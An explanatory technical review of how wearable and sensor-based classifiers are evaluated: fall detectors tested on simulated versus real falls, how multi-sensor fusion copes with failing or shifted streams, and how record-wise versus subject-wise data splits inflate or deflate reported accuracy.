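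On average, the algorithms detected 57% of the falls, with a specificity of 83%. They raised between 3 and 85 false alarms a day in recordings from three of the wearers. The developers' original results, which came from simulations, averaged 91% sensitivity and 99% specificity, according to *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018).

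The drop in average specificity came mainly from a few algorithms. Ten of the thirteen stayed above 94%. Two others scored below 20% because Bagalà and colleagues, on the advice of the algorithms' designers, had set the thresholds low enough to catch every fall in the data.

The drop in sensitivity must have occurred because the falls themselves produced different signals. Sensitivity is calculated only from the windows that contain a fall, so a change in how often people fall cannot by itself alter it. If label shift had been the only change, the algorithms would still have detected about 91% of the falls. Several algorithms raised an alarm only if the wearer was lying down afterwards, but many of the patients landed on their knees or buttocks, or against a table, and never lay flat. Other algorithms required a harder impact or a faster descent than real falls often produced.

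The algorithm with the best balance detected 24 of the 29 falls and wrongly flagged 39 other windows. Its developers had reported 100% sensitivity and specificity on simulated falls. Using those laboratory figures, the inversion method would have counted all 63 flagged windows as falls, more than twice the true number.

### Later tests on real falls

Some later detectors performed better. In *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, Aziz, Klenk and colleagues (2017) trained a support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin) on falls simulated by ten young adults. The researchers chose the simulated falls to match the most common causes of falls in long-term care. The system detected eight of ten real falls among 19 older adults. It raised 0.05 false alarms an hour in a Canadian care home and 0.15 in a German hospital group.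 It raised none in 28.6 hours of recordings from young adults, but at the care home's rate only one or two would be expected in that time.

*Support Vector Machine Classifiers Show High Generalizability in Automatic Fall Detection* (Alizadeh, Bogdan and colleagues, 2021) reports an even better result for a support vector machine also trained on simulated falls, with 98% sensitivity and 94% specificity on 15 real falls. A random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees, did just as well on simulated falls, but its specificity dropped from 97% to 27% on the real data. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers cut each fall window by hand around the known moment of impact. Their non-fall data consisted of the four seconds before each fall, or one minute in all, which is far too little to predict false alarms over a day.

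*Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent comparison, found poor transfer from simulated to real falls. The researchers trained six methods on 465 simulated falls and tested them on continuous recordings of 150 real falls from 54 people. F1 ranged from 0.74 to 0.98 on simulated falls and from 0.37 to 0.67 on real ones. The researchers also trained the same methods on real falls and tested them on people who were not in the training data. The table shows the sensitivities.

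| Method | Trained and tested on simulated falls | Trained on simulated, tested on real | Trained and tested on real falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 99% | 37% | 89% |
| MiniRocket | 99% | 36% | 82% |
| WEASEL | 95% | 24% | 80% |
| QUANT | 94% | 48% | 80% |
| MrSQM | 97% | 67% | 68% |
| FallLM | 97% | 67% | 87% |

Five of the six methods detected far more falls after training on real ones, so the low figures in the middle column are largely due to the training data. Four of the methods reached an F1 between 0.80 and 0.83, with most of the improvement coming from just the first 28 to 56 real falls.

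FallLM makes the cause easier to see because it describes each window with a few readable symbols, including one for impact strength. When it was trained on simulated falls, all 20 of its strongest patterns for a fall involved an impact above 2.5 g (2.5 times the acceleration of gravity). When it was trained on real falls, some of the strongest patterns involved impacts between 1.8 and 2.5 g. A detector trained only on hard falls will miss softer ones. Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* that existing phone and watch systems struggle with soft falls, and that performance drops notably when a detector moves from stored data to live use.

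Training on real falls brings other methods to a similar level. Palmerini and colleagues used 143 real falls from 40 people and 180 hours of daily activity from 15 people. Their best model detected 81% of the falls and raised 0.56 false alarms an hour. In *costream*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on real falls and ran them over 20-minute recordings without marking where the fall was. The best one detected 75% of falls and raised 0.35 false alarms an hour. With a lower threshold, it detected 94% but raised 3.41 false alarms an hour.

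These results are encouraging but not independent, because Palmerini, Alizadeh, Aderinola and their colleagues all took their real falls from FARSEEING, a European repository of falls mostly from people at high risk. A detector that works on one group of real fallers may fail on another. When Palmerini and colleagues tested an older algorithm whose developers had reported 80% sensitivity on real falls, it detected 30% of theirs and raised far more false alarms than in the original study.

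Many developers still rely on simulations. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a 2026 review, found that most wearable systems had been tested only on healthy volunteers. The reported accuracy was 100% in some of those tests.

### Why count false alarms per day?

How often a detector raises false alarms depends on both its specificity and how many decisions it makes. Bagalà and colleagues give the example of a 48-hour recording divided into 2,880 one-minute windows. If a detector wrongly flags 100 of them, its specificity is over 96%, yet the wearer gets about two false alarms an hour. Palmerini and colleagues classified about 115 windows an hour, and one of their models raised more than five false alarms an hour with a specificity of 95.5%. A detector that makes a decision every second with 99.9% specificity would still raise about 86 false alarms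 a day.

Specificity also depends on which windows researchers count as non-falls. Bagalà and colleagues left out periods of rest and kept 1,170 active windows. The best-balanced algorithm raised 39 false alarms in those windows, a specificity of 96.7%. Including rest would have brought the total to 10,050 windows and the specificity to 99.6%, because none of the algorithms raised an alarm during rest. Either way, wearers would have had 39 false alarms in 168 hours, or between five and six a day. Broadley and colleagues reviewed 22 tests on real falls and found no agreed definition of a non-fall. In one of those tests, specificity was between 83% and 91% under a narrow definition and at least 98% under a broader one.

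Rounding specificity can hide differences in false alarm rates. Aziz and colleagues list a specificity of 99.99% for both a care-home resident with 0.03 false alarms an hour and a hospital patient with 0.30. Over 24 hours, the resident would get less than one false alarm and the patient about seven.

Estimates of alarms per day can show that a detector with impressive laboratory results is unusable. *MicroNAS* (2025) describes a detector that would catch 97 of 100 falls by people with a lower-limb amputation, but its developers calculate that a moderately active wearer would get 936 false alarms a day. *TaFall* (2026), which describes a thermal-sensor system, warns that even a 2% false alarm rate can mean dozens of needless alerts a day.

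Daily counts also have weaknesses, one of which is that they depend on how much the wearer moves. Palmerini and colleagues recorded the daily activity of 15 people for twelve hours each. One person produced three windows with enough movement to need classifying, and another produced 8,503. An average over such different people may describe none of them well. The count also depends on when the system treats several detections as one alarm. In *costream*, Aderinola and colleagues merged detections less than a minute apart, so each false alarm from one neural network combined about six false detections.

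Broadley and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity, precision and F1, none of which requires a count of non-falls. But falls are far more frequent in tests than in daily life, which inflates precision and F1. The best model of Palmerini and colleagues had a precision of 53.7% in a test with 143 falls and only 180 hours of ordinary activity. It raised 0.56 false alarms an hour. If someone wore it for twelve hours a day and fell once a week, which is very often, they would get about 47 false alarms for each fall, and fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real.

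## Does combining more streams protect against shift?

Combining streams protects a classifier against some changes and exposes it to others. When streams make their errors independently, a clear reading from one can outweigh a misleading reading from another. But a fused classifier learns from the training data how much weight to give each stream. If a heavily weighted stream differs in deployment from the training data, the fused classifier can become less accurate than a classifier that uses only one of the streams.

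### A worked example with two streams

Suppose a classifier has to tell stairs from walking, the two activities are equally common, and each stream supplies one number per window. The first stream's number averages +1 on stairs and −1 during walking. The second's averages +2 and −2, so it separates the activities better. Within each activity, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1.

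A classifier that uses only one stream predicts "stairs" when that stream's number is above zero. With the first stream, it is wrong only when the variation exceeds one standard deviation in the wrong direction, so it is right 84.1% of the time. With the second stream, it is wrong only when the variation exceeds two standard deviations in that direction, so it is right 97.7% of the time.

A fused classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the averages are ±m₁ and ±m₂, then

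accuracy = Φ((w₁m₁ + w₂m₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. The best weights are proportional to the averages, so here the second stream counts double. That gives Φ(5/√5) = Φ(2.24), or 98.7%.

Suppose the second sensor works loose after release, and its number varies around zero whatever the wearer does. Then m₂ is 0 but the sensor's weight is still 2, and accuracy falls to Φ(1/√5) = Φ(0.45), or 67.3%. The first stream alone would still give 84.1%.

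Equal weights would have limited the damage. They give 98.3% when both streams work and 76.0% when the second one fails, so on average they do better than the original weights once failures affect more than about 5% of windows. The original weights still do better than the first stream alone unless failures affect more than 46% of windows. Fusion may therefore be the right choice for users as a group, but with the original weights, someone whose sensor is permanently loose gets 67.3% all the time.

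Late fusion has the same problem. If each stream has its own classifier and the system averages their two probabilities, it makes exactly the same decisions as the weighted sum in this example. The loose sensor's classifier still converts readings into probabilities as it did in training, so pure noise produces a probability above 90% or below 10% in 58% of windows, rather than staying near 50%.

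### One motion sensor or two?

Adding a gyroscope to an accelerometer had both good and bad effects in *BenchHAR*, a comparison of activity recognition methods on 14 datasets. Cai and colleagues tested every design with the accelerometer alone and with both sensors. For new people from datasets used in training, the gyroscope raised the average F1 from 70.3% to 73.1%. The standard deviations across the four methods were 4.2 and 1.3 points, so the ranges within one standard deviation of each average overlap. About two-thirds of the gain came from one method, CRT, which rose from 64.2% to 71.8%. The other three gained just over one point on average.

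On unfamiliar datasets, the accelerometer-only models did better overall. The best of them scored 61.3%, and the same design with a gyroscope scored 54.1%. The standard deviations across the five groups of datasets were 5.6 and 6.7 points, so these ranges overlap too. However, both versions were tested on the same five groups, and some groups may be harder than others, so comparing the two versions within each group would be more informative than checking whether the ranges overlap.

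However, CRT improved with the gyroscope in eight of its twelve designs. The best two-sensor model reached an F1 of 61.0%, slightly below the best single-sensor model. A two-sensor model had the highest accuracy, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Cai and colleagues suggest that recognizing the eight activities depends mainly on accelerometer data. That would explain why adding a gyroscope makes little difference, but not why the gyroscope helped with new people and often hurt performance on new datasets. Perhaps the classifiers learned rotation patterns that depended on how each study attached its devices. These patterns would still help with a new person in the same study but could mislead a classifier in a different study.

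### Reliance on one dominant stream

Some of the clearest evidence of reliance on one stream comes from self-driving research, where systems combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The systems locate vehicles, pedestrians and other objects in three dimensions. Researchers score them by average precision (AP), which summarizes precision across all sensitivity levels, and by mean average precision (mAP), which averages AP across object types. A perfect score is 100.

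In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) removed one sensor at a time from BEVFusion, a widely used design for combining camera and lidar data. It scored 66.9 mAP with both sensors, 56.4 without the camera and 1.1 without lidar. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) report 35.6 for a camera-only version on the same set of driving scenes. The images therefore contained useful information, but the fused network had apparently learned to use them only in combination with lidar data.

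Partial faults did much less damage. Kumar and colleagues blurred parts of the images or deleted lidar points at random, without retraining the network.

| Input | mAP |
|---|---|
| Camera alone | 35.6 |
| Lidar alone | 64.7 |
| Lidar alone, 90% of points deleted | 34.1 |
| Both | 68.5 |
| Both, images partly blurred | 65.7 |
| Both, 90% of lidar points deleted | 50.1 |

In these tests, fusion did protect against a fault in one stream. The fused system did slightly better than lidar alone when the images were blurred, and much better than the camera alone when most of the lidar points were missing. The remaining lidar points were still accurate, though, and real snow or dirt may also cause wrong readings.

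In wearables, too, the damage depends on which stream is lost. In *VCR* (2026), a network tested on DaLiA, a dataset of daily activities, had an F1 of 0.50 without its pulse and skin-conductance sensors, and 0.22 without its pulse sensor and accelerometer.

### Errors that occur together

Two sensors that each fail 1% of the time will fail together 0.01% of the time if their failures are independent, but 1% of the time if the same snowstorms cause both to fail. The sensors' individual failure rates are not enough to distinguish these cases.

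Errors can also become correlated without either stream getting worse. In the worked example, suppose the wearer moves both sensors to the same loose belt, and their readings now have a correlation of 0.5 within each activity. Each stream alone is as accurate as before, but the variance of the fused score rises from 5 to 7. Fused accuracy falls from 98.7% to 97.1%, slightly below the 97.7% of the second stream alone.

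Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, studied a case in which bad weather affects several streams at once. Engineers often pair lidar with radar because radar copes better with weather, but in severe weather both sensors receive fewer reflections. A camera could fill in the missing information unless snow or rain covers its lens. They added a camera to two existing lidar-and-radar detectors, 3D-LRF and L4DR, and grouped the test drives by how much of the camera's view was obscured. The table shows AP for detecting cars, judged by their position seen from above.

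| Detector and streams | Clear image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF, camera weighted by reliability | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera added | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, camera weighted by reliability | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |

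Adding an ordinary camera improved results when the image was clear and worsened them when it was obscured. For 3D-LRF, the camera lowered the score by 13 points when the image was fully obscured, but raised the overall score from 64.5 to 65.7. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have added the camera. The training data included varied weather, so adding a camera can hurt even in familiar conditions.

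Scores within a column can be compared fairly because the systems faced the same scenes. Comparisons along a row are less reliable because the scenes differ as well as the visibility. Park and colleagues also report results by type of weather, in which the L4DR detector without a camera scored 89.7 in fog but 76.8 in normal weather, presumably because the foggy drives happened to be easier.

### Missing and delayed streams

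Short gaps in a signal usually do less harm than the loss of a whole stream, because the readings on either side of a gap still carry much of the information. *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) compares several kinds of failure on Opportunity, a dataset with many body-worn sensors. One neural network lost about two points of F1 when readings were missing at scattered moments or in blocks, and between 5.6 and 8.3 points when a whole axis, sensor type or body position failed.

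Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *MuteBench*, found a similar difference on seven of nine datasets of physiological signals. They also tried to reconstruct missing parts of heart recordings with a generative model, which improved classification when stretches of the signal were missing but not when entire channels were.

Having many similar streams helps up to a point. In *Co-Learning for Missing Arbitrary Modalities in Multi-modal Classification* (2026), losing one of 19 streams did little damage to activity recognition, probably because the other 18 held much of the same information. The damage was much more noticeable when most of the streams were missing.

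A delayed stream can cause errors even if its data is complete and accurate. If a watch's data reaches the phone two seconds late, two-fifths of the watch data in each five-second window belongs to the previous window. The classifier may then combine thigh data from climbing stairs with wrist data from walking along the corridor beforehand. Essl and colleagues measured the effect of such timing mismatches between camera and lidar. BEVFusion's score on a composite measure of detection quality fell from 70 to 63, 54 and 47 as the mismatch increased over three levels.

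### Streams that encode the training population's habits

The night-shift nurse also shows how a context stream, such as the time of day, can overrule another stream that is correct. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether she is asleep or sitting at her desk at 3 a.m. Her movement data favour sitting by 20 to 1. But in the training data, people were asleep at that hour 49 times as often as they were sitting, although the two were equally common over the whole day.

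If the streams are independent given the activity, the classifier multiplies their odds and gets 49 to 20, or about 2.5 to 1, in favour of sleep. Movement alone would have given the right answer. A check for faulty sensors would find nothing wrong, because the clock is working correctly.

A physical signal can also encode the setting where it was recorded. *XAI2CSI* (Guarino, Nascita and colleagues, 2026) recognizes activities from the way people's bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. Walls and furniture reflect the same signals, so each room leaves its own pattern in the data. The method uses early fusion to combine two streams, the signal's amplitude and the phase difference between receiving antennas. Three people took part, in three rooms with three receivers, and the classes were walking, running, jumping, sitting and an empty room.

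Models trained on every person, room and receiver position were right 88% to 98% of the time on later parts of the same recordings. For a person left out of training, accuracy was at most 65%, and the models that used amplitude did best. For new rooms and receiver positions, the models that used phase did slightly better, but none exceeded 28% in the office, where guessing among five classes would give about 20%.

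For one unfamiliar person, single-stream models often mistook an empty room for an activity, while the early-fusion model recognized the empty room almost perfectly. Running and sitting remained difficult even with both streams.

To find out why, Guarino and colleagues used SAGE, a method that estimates how much a model's error grows when an input is withheld. The fused models relied mostly on amplitude, which the researchers call a "leaky shortcut" because it depends heavily on the person and the room. The models made almost no use of phase, though it must have had some effect, because adding it fixed the empty-room errors. The study tested only three people and one network design, so it offers a plausible explanation for the losses but not a reliable estimate of their size.

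### What each method of fusion assumes

Early fusion depends on every stream being present, aligned in time with the others, and related to them as it was in training. This makes it the method most directly vulnerable to delays and missing inputs.

With late fusion, the system can leave out a missing stream's score without inventing a value for it. The method assumes that each remaining score means what it meant in training, which was not true of the loose sensor's score in the worked example. A rule that adds up evidence from each stream also assumes that the streams don't share errors.

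Developers can prepare a network for missing inputs by removing streams at random during training. Essl and colleagues trained a modified BEVFusion with some inputs from both sensors, some from lidar alone and some from the camera alone. Its score rose from 56.4 to 64.5 without the camera and from 1.1 to 20.0 without lidar. It also rose slightly, to 67.4, with both sensors present. *ActivityNarrated* (2026) reports that models trained with sensors at 15 body positions lost accuracy only gradually when fewer positions were available.

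Randomly removing streams during training assumes that streams will fail in use as they did in training, by disappearing. Essl and colleagues found that it helped much less when streams were present but degraded or misaligned. Averaged over fog, motion blur, weakened lidar and misalignment, the ordinary network kept 74.9% of its normal score and the modified one 76.8%. Zheng and colleagues also found that random removal helped within the range of data loss used in training. Their benchmark applied the same pattern of missing data in training and testing, so it measures how well a model tolerates the kinds of failure it was trained on.

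Weighting by estimated reliability is meant to deal with streams that are present but wrong. Park and colleagues labelled each training image as clear, partly obscured or fully obscured. A small network learned from these labels, and from how well the image matched the lidar and radar data at the same point, to give each part of an image a reliability between 0 and 1. The detector then multiplied the image features by 0.2 + 0.8 × reliability, so even a region with a reliability of 0 kept a fifth of its strength. This removed nearly all the harm from obscured images (see the table above).

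Without the labels, the network had to learn reliability only from its success at detecting cars, and L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4, below that of the same system with no weighting. *SARFusion* (2026) describes a related design that keeps separate camera, lidar and fused branches and selects among them for each object. But flexible weighting does not guarantee robustness. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, designs that route inputs through specialized sub-networks generally lost the most accuracy when streams were missing.

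Reliability weighting depends on the system detecting failures from its inputs. The part that estimates reliability is a trained model, so its estimates may be wrong for unfamiliar kinds of failure. The system would also give full weight to the nurse's clock, because the time is correct.

### Testing the streams separately and together

Checking for these failures requires testing each stream alone, the fused system with each stream removed, and the fused system with each stream shifted, all on the same cases as the intact system. The table shows these tests on the worked example. "Stuck" means the second stream always reads +2, its average on stairs.

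| Condition | First stream alone | Second stream alone | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 84.1% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| First stream removed | – | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Second stream removed | 84.1% | – | 84.1% |
| Second stream contains only noise | 84.1% | 50.0% | 67.3% |
| Second stream stuck | 84.1% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| Errors correlated at 0.5 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 97.1% |

Here the system replaces a removed stream with zero, which favours neither activity. A developer who tested only removal would conclude that losing the second stream lowers the score by about 15 points, and would miss the much larger drops from noise and a stuck sensor. The correlated errors do not show up in either stream alone, so the developer has to run the fused system to find them.

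Testing a stream alone requires training a separate classifier on that stream. Testing removal means taking the stream out of the finished fused system without retraining the system. Both tests are necessary because the first measures how much information the stream contains and the second measures how well the fused system works without it. In the camera example, the first test gave 35.6 and the second gave 1.1.

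The shifts should imitate faults and changes that are likely in use. For motion sensors, the tester can rotate the axes, delay one device by two seconds or freeze a reading at its last value. For a context stream, the tester can combine one person's movements with the timetable of someone who works nights. These artificial changes keep everything else the same, but they may be milder than real ones, so recordings made in bad weather or with loose sensors are also valuable.

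Testing every combination of working streams is impractical when there are many. With 19 streams, there are 524,287 combinations in which at least one works. A tester can instead remove each stream individually, then remove groups that could fail from a common cause. For example, a watch's accelerometer and gyroscope share a battery, so the tester should also run the phone with both removed.

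## Which way of splitting the data matches the intended use?

Most developers have a single labelled dataset and have to hold back part of it for testing. The simplest way is to shuffle all the windows and set aside a fifth of them. This record-wise split usually puts windows from every participant in both the training set and the test set. A subject-wise split holds back whole people, so nobody is in both. With either kind, testers often use cross-validation, which means repeating the split with a different part of the data (a fold) held back each time and averaging the scores.

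The two splits can give very different scores for the same method and data. For a product sold to people who aren't in the dataset, the record-wise score is nearly always too high.

### Near copies in both sets

Suppose five-second windows start every 2.5 seconds, so each one shares half its readings with the window before it and the other half with the window after it. If a random split puts 80% of the windows in the training set, both neighbours of a test window will be in that set 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). In those cases the classifier has already been trained on every reading in the test window, usually with the correct label.

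Windows of L readings that start s readings apart share (L − s)/L of their readings with each neighbour. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to work out from a phone's magnetic sensor which stretch of an old mine somebody was walking through. Their windows held up to 700 readings and could start one reading apart, an overlap of up to 99.86%. When the windows started 100 readings apart instead of two, precision on a random split fell by a median of 26 points. Having fewer windows to train on may explain part of that drop.

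Removing the overlap does not solve the problem, because consecutive windows of someone walking down a long corridor still contain nearly the same signal. In *Let's (not) stick together*, Hammerla and Plötz (2015) noted that neighbouring segments are not statistically independent and proposed keeping runs of them together when splitting the data. On two datasets, this significantly lowered the scores for a variety of features and classifiers. Prolonged, repetitive activities were particularly affected, as one would expect, since ten minutes of walking gives 120 similar five-second windows and a single jump gives only one.

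Near copies of training examples in the test set can inflate a score even when the people stay the same. In *Too Good To Be True*, Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2024) classified activities in a smart home from motion and door sensors. They used windows of 30 sensor events that moved forward one event at a time, so consecutive windows shared 29 events. F1 was 86.7% with a random split and 58.5% when they kept each day's data together. With the random split, the classifier seemed to recognize when people took their morning and evening medicines more than 88% of the time, but this fell to under 10% on unseen days. Some of the drop may reflect real differences between days, but none of it comes from testing in a different home.

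### Recognizing the person instead of the illness

Windows from the same person resemble one another even when they were recorded hours apart. This matters most when the label describes the person, as a diagnosis does.

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four people. Two are healthy and always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres a second. The other two have Parkinson's disease and always walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the illness here, so a classifier tested on people it has not seen would be right about half the time. With ten recordings of each person and a record-wise split, it would be right every time, because it would have learned, for example, that anybody who walks at exactly 0.4 metres a second is healthy.

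In activity recognition each person has many labels, so a classifier can't infer the label from identity alone, but it can still match a window of someone's walking to other windows of the same person's walking. Saeb and colleagues compared record-wise and subject-wise splits on phone recordings of 30 people doing six activities, cut into 10,299 windows of 2.56 seconds. With a record-wise split, random forests had an error rate of about 2%, whether the data came from two people or from 30. With a subject-wise split, the error rate was 27% when the classifier was trained on one person and tested on another. It fell to 9% with 15 people in the training set and to about 7% with 29. A developer who saw only the record-wise results would have had no reason to recruit more participants.

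The windows in this dataset overlap by half, so the 2% reflects near copies as well as familiar people. Saeb and colleagues isolated the personal component with a simulation, in which each feature of each record was a sum:

value = a × illness + b × personal offset + c × variation between records + d × noise

Illness was +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. The offset and the variation were random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The researchers fixed a at 0.5 and d at 0.1, varied b and c between 0 and 2, and generated 100 records of ten features for each of 4 to 32 people. When b is 2, ordinary differences between people have a standard deviation twice the gap between the average patient and the average healthy person. This makes it hard to diagnose someone who has no records in the training set. If c is small, however, it is easy to recognize someone whose other records are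 in the training set.

Because the data were artificial, the researchers could generate ten more people and measure the true error on them. The subject-wise estimate was close to the true error, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. The gap was widest with few people and was smaller, but still present, with 32. Every simulated person came from the same population, so the result supports subject-wise splits only for new users who resemble the participants.

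### The objections to subject-wise splits

Two reviewers of that paper, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, thought its advice was too simple. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains their comments and a reply from Saeb's team.

Little's central argument is that if every recording is an independent draw from a mixture of people, each with their own typical values, a random split gives the training and test sets the same distribution. The record-wise score is then a sound estimate of the error on further draws from that mixture. Splitting the data by person makes the two distributions differ, so the score no longer estimates that error. He illustrated this with voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. For one feature, each participant's values differed significantly from everyone else's, yet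 successive recordings from the same person were almost uncorrelated.

The reasoning is correct for further recordings from the same people. But a product for new users will encounter the mismatch Little describes, so its test should include that mismatch. Saeb's team replied similarly that if the participants are a random sample of the intended users, a participant the classifier wasn't trained on fairly represents a future customer.

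Little's other objections are harder to dismiss. One is that removing a person from the training data can remove part of the pattern the classifier needs to learn, so it underfits. This can make the finished product look worse than it is. In the activity data, two-fold testing trained the classifier on 15 people and gave an error of 9%, but a product trained on all 30 would probably have an error closer to 7%.

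Subject-wise scores are also imprecise when there are few people, even if each person contributes many windows. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) cites a review of 65 smartphone studies with a median of 52 participants. If a classifier diagnoses 80% of 52 people correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Holding out one person at a time makes each individual result even noisier, and Varoquaux recommends repeated splits with test sets of 10% to 20% of the data.

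The most important objection is confounding. Suppose that all the healthy participants are younger than the ill ones. A classifier can then do well by detecting signs of age, even on people it hasn't seen before. Little worried that researchers would trust such a result just because it came from the recommended kind of split. To detect the problem, the tester has to compare ill and healthy people of similar age. Varoquaux describes a similar check in a study that predicted people's age from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, so the researchers also tested the model on a subset of scans chosen so that age and movement were uncorrelated.

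Saeb's team conceded that even with subject-wise testing, a developer who keeps adjusting a classifier after seeing its scores gradually fits it to the test subjects. They suggested isolating the test data from the start or registering a replication study in advance. Saeb's team makes the stronger case for using subject-wise splits when the classifier will be used on new people. Little correctly points out that this split reveals a classifier's reliance on identity but doesn't remove it. He suggested running both subject-wise and record-wise splits and looking for the cause if the results disagree.

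Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, have since compared record-wise and subject-wise splits on the dataset behind Little's illustration, which contains 5,875 recordings from 42 people. They predicted how severe each person's symptoms were and measured R², the share of the variation in severity that the predictions account for. R² is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and negative for a model that does worse. It was 0.105 with the record-wise split and −0.037 with the subject-wise split. The subject-wise model relied mainly on age, which differs between people but not between one person's recordings. Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the record-wise model had largely learned who each patient was. A more flexible model did even worse on new people. Perhaps 42 people are too few to learn from, as Little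 might reply, but either way the model was of no use for new patients.

### How large is the gap?

The size of the gap depends on the task. *Human Activity Recognition* (2024) compares the two splits on wrist-sensor data from eight people, and Tello and colleagues cite a comparison on MotionSense, a phone dataset. The table lists both comparisons alongside the results of Saeb and colleagues, the mine experiment of Platte and colleagues, and a second test by Datta and Miranda Soberanis, who tried to detect Parkinson's disease from 195 voice recordings of 32 people.

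| Data and measure | Record-wise | Subject-wise |
|---|---|---|
| Six activities, phone, accuracy | 98% | 93% |
| MotionSense, F1 | 99.4% | 92.1% |
| Activities, wrist sensor, accuracy | 89% | 76% |
| Parkinson's disease from voice, AUC | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Location in a mine, median precision | 99.2% | 53.2% |

In the mine, both the phone and the person were new. When only the phone was new, the median precision was 79.7%. The voice classifier's record-wise score was inflated, but the classifier still did better than guessing on new people.

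Average accuracy can hide complete failure on one activity. In the wrist-sensor study, accuracy on Nordic walking fell from 98% to 0%, probably because there were few examples of it. Accuracy also varied widely between people, and the highest for any one person was 87%.

Sometimes there is no loss at all. Scheurer, Tedesco and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Person-Specific and Independent Models on Subject-Dependent and Independent Human Activity Recognition*, summarize a comparison by Jordao and colleagues that kept each trial whole, a trial being one person's performance of an activity or sequence of activities. One method was right 92% of the time on new trials by familiar people and 95% of the time on new people in one dataset. In another, the figures were 81% and 85%. Its averages over six datasets were 76% and 69%, so familiarity did help overall. But where it made no difference,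 near copies may account for most of the advantage that a record-wise split would have shown. (If people performed an activity only once, though, holding back that trial removes their only example of it, which would also make familiarity look less useful.)

Reviews suggest that many researchers still use record-wise splits or don't make clear how they split the data. In 2017, Saeb and colleagues found record-wise splits in 28 of 62 papers that used wearables or phones for clinical prediction. The median error was 5.6% in those papers and 13% in the others, although the papers differed in their tasks and methods. The two groups had about the same number of citations. Tello and colleagues list 18 activity recognition papers from 2017 to 2023 that split windows at random, but they don't claim the list is complete.

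Later reviews use looser categories, so their counts cannot establish a trend. *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings* found that 13 of 28 studies did not explicitly address leakage between training and test participants. *The AHEPA EEG benchmark*, a review of dementia detection from brain recordings, placed 22 of 46 studies in its weakest category. Many were placed there because they had divided short stretches of recording at random, but the category also covers other faults.

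### Products that learn from their own user

A subject-wise split is the wrong test for a product that each user will calibrate. Scheurer and colleagues compared general models with models trained on a single person, using four algorithms and eight datasets. The personal models did 43.5% better for people in the training data, while the general models did 55.9% better for everyone else. Testing with a subject-wise split would therefore have favoured the general model, even for a product whose users all supply labelled examples.

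*A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026) describes a ring that estimates blood pressure. It argues that whether a split leaks information depends on what the developer claims. Its main analyses use the same people for training and testing, and it separately reports results for people not in the training data.

A random split is still wrong for a calibrated product, although *Human Activity Recognition* recommends it for personalized systems. Saeb's team pointed out that it lets the classifier learn from recordings made after the ones it is tested on. The tester should train on each person's earlier data and test on their later data. *IMU-Bench* (2026) splits each recording this way, using the first 80% for training and the last 20% for testing, with one window removed at the boundary. For a watch that people will wear for months, the later data should come from other days,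 because changes such as a loose strap or new shoes seldom occur partway through a recording.

Many products combine a general model with a short calibration. Evaluators can imitate this by training the model on other people's data, calibrating it on the first ten minutes of a held-out person's data, and testing it on data from that person's later days.

### Six designs compared

| Design | Question it answers | What is held out | What may still leak | What it cannot show |
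|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-wise | How well can the classifier fill gaps in recordings it has partly seen? | Random windows | Neighbouring windows, identity | Accuracy for new people or on later days |
| Within-person over time | How well will it work later for people who supplied data? | Each person's later recordings | Windows across the boundary, scaling based on the whole recording | Accuracy for new people |
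| Subject-wise | How well will it work for new people under the same study conditions? | Whole people | Duplicate participants, tuning on the test people | Effects of new devices or sites, confounding by age |
| Leave one site or dataset out | How well will it work somewhere new? | All data from one source | People or recordings shared between sources | Which difference caused a loss |
| Later period | How well will it work after time has passed? | All data after a date | Returning participants, tuning on the later data | The effect of time alone, if people or devices also change |
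| Prospective trial | How well does the finished product work for its intended users? | Data collected after the developer freezes the classifier | Adjustments during the trial, labellers who see the classifier's answers | Accuracy on very rare events, other groups or later changes |

Several of these leaks come from steps developers take before splitting the data. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, advise fitting every such step on the training folds alone, including scaling features, filling in missing values, choosing features and tuning.

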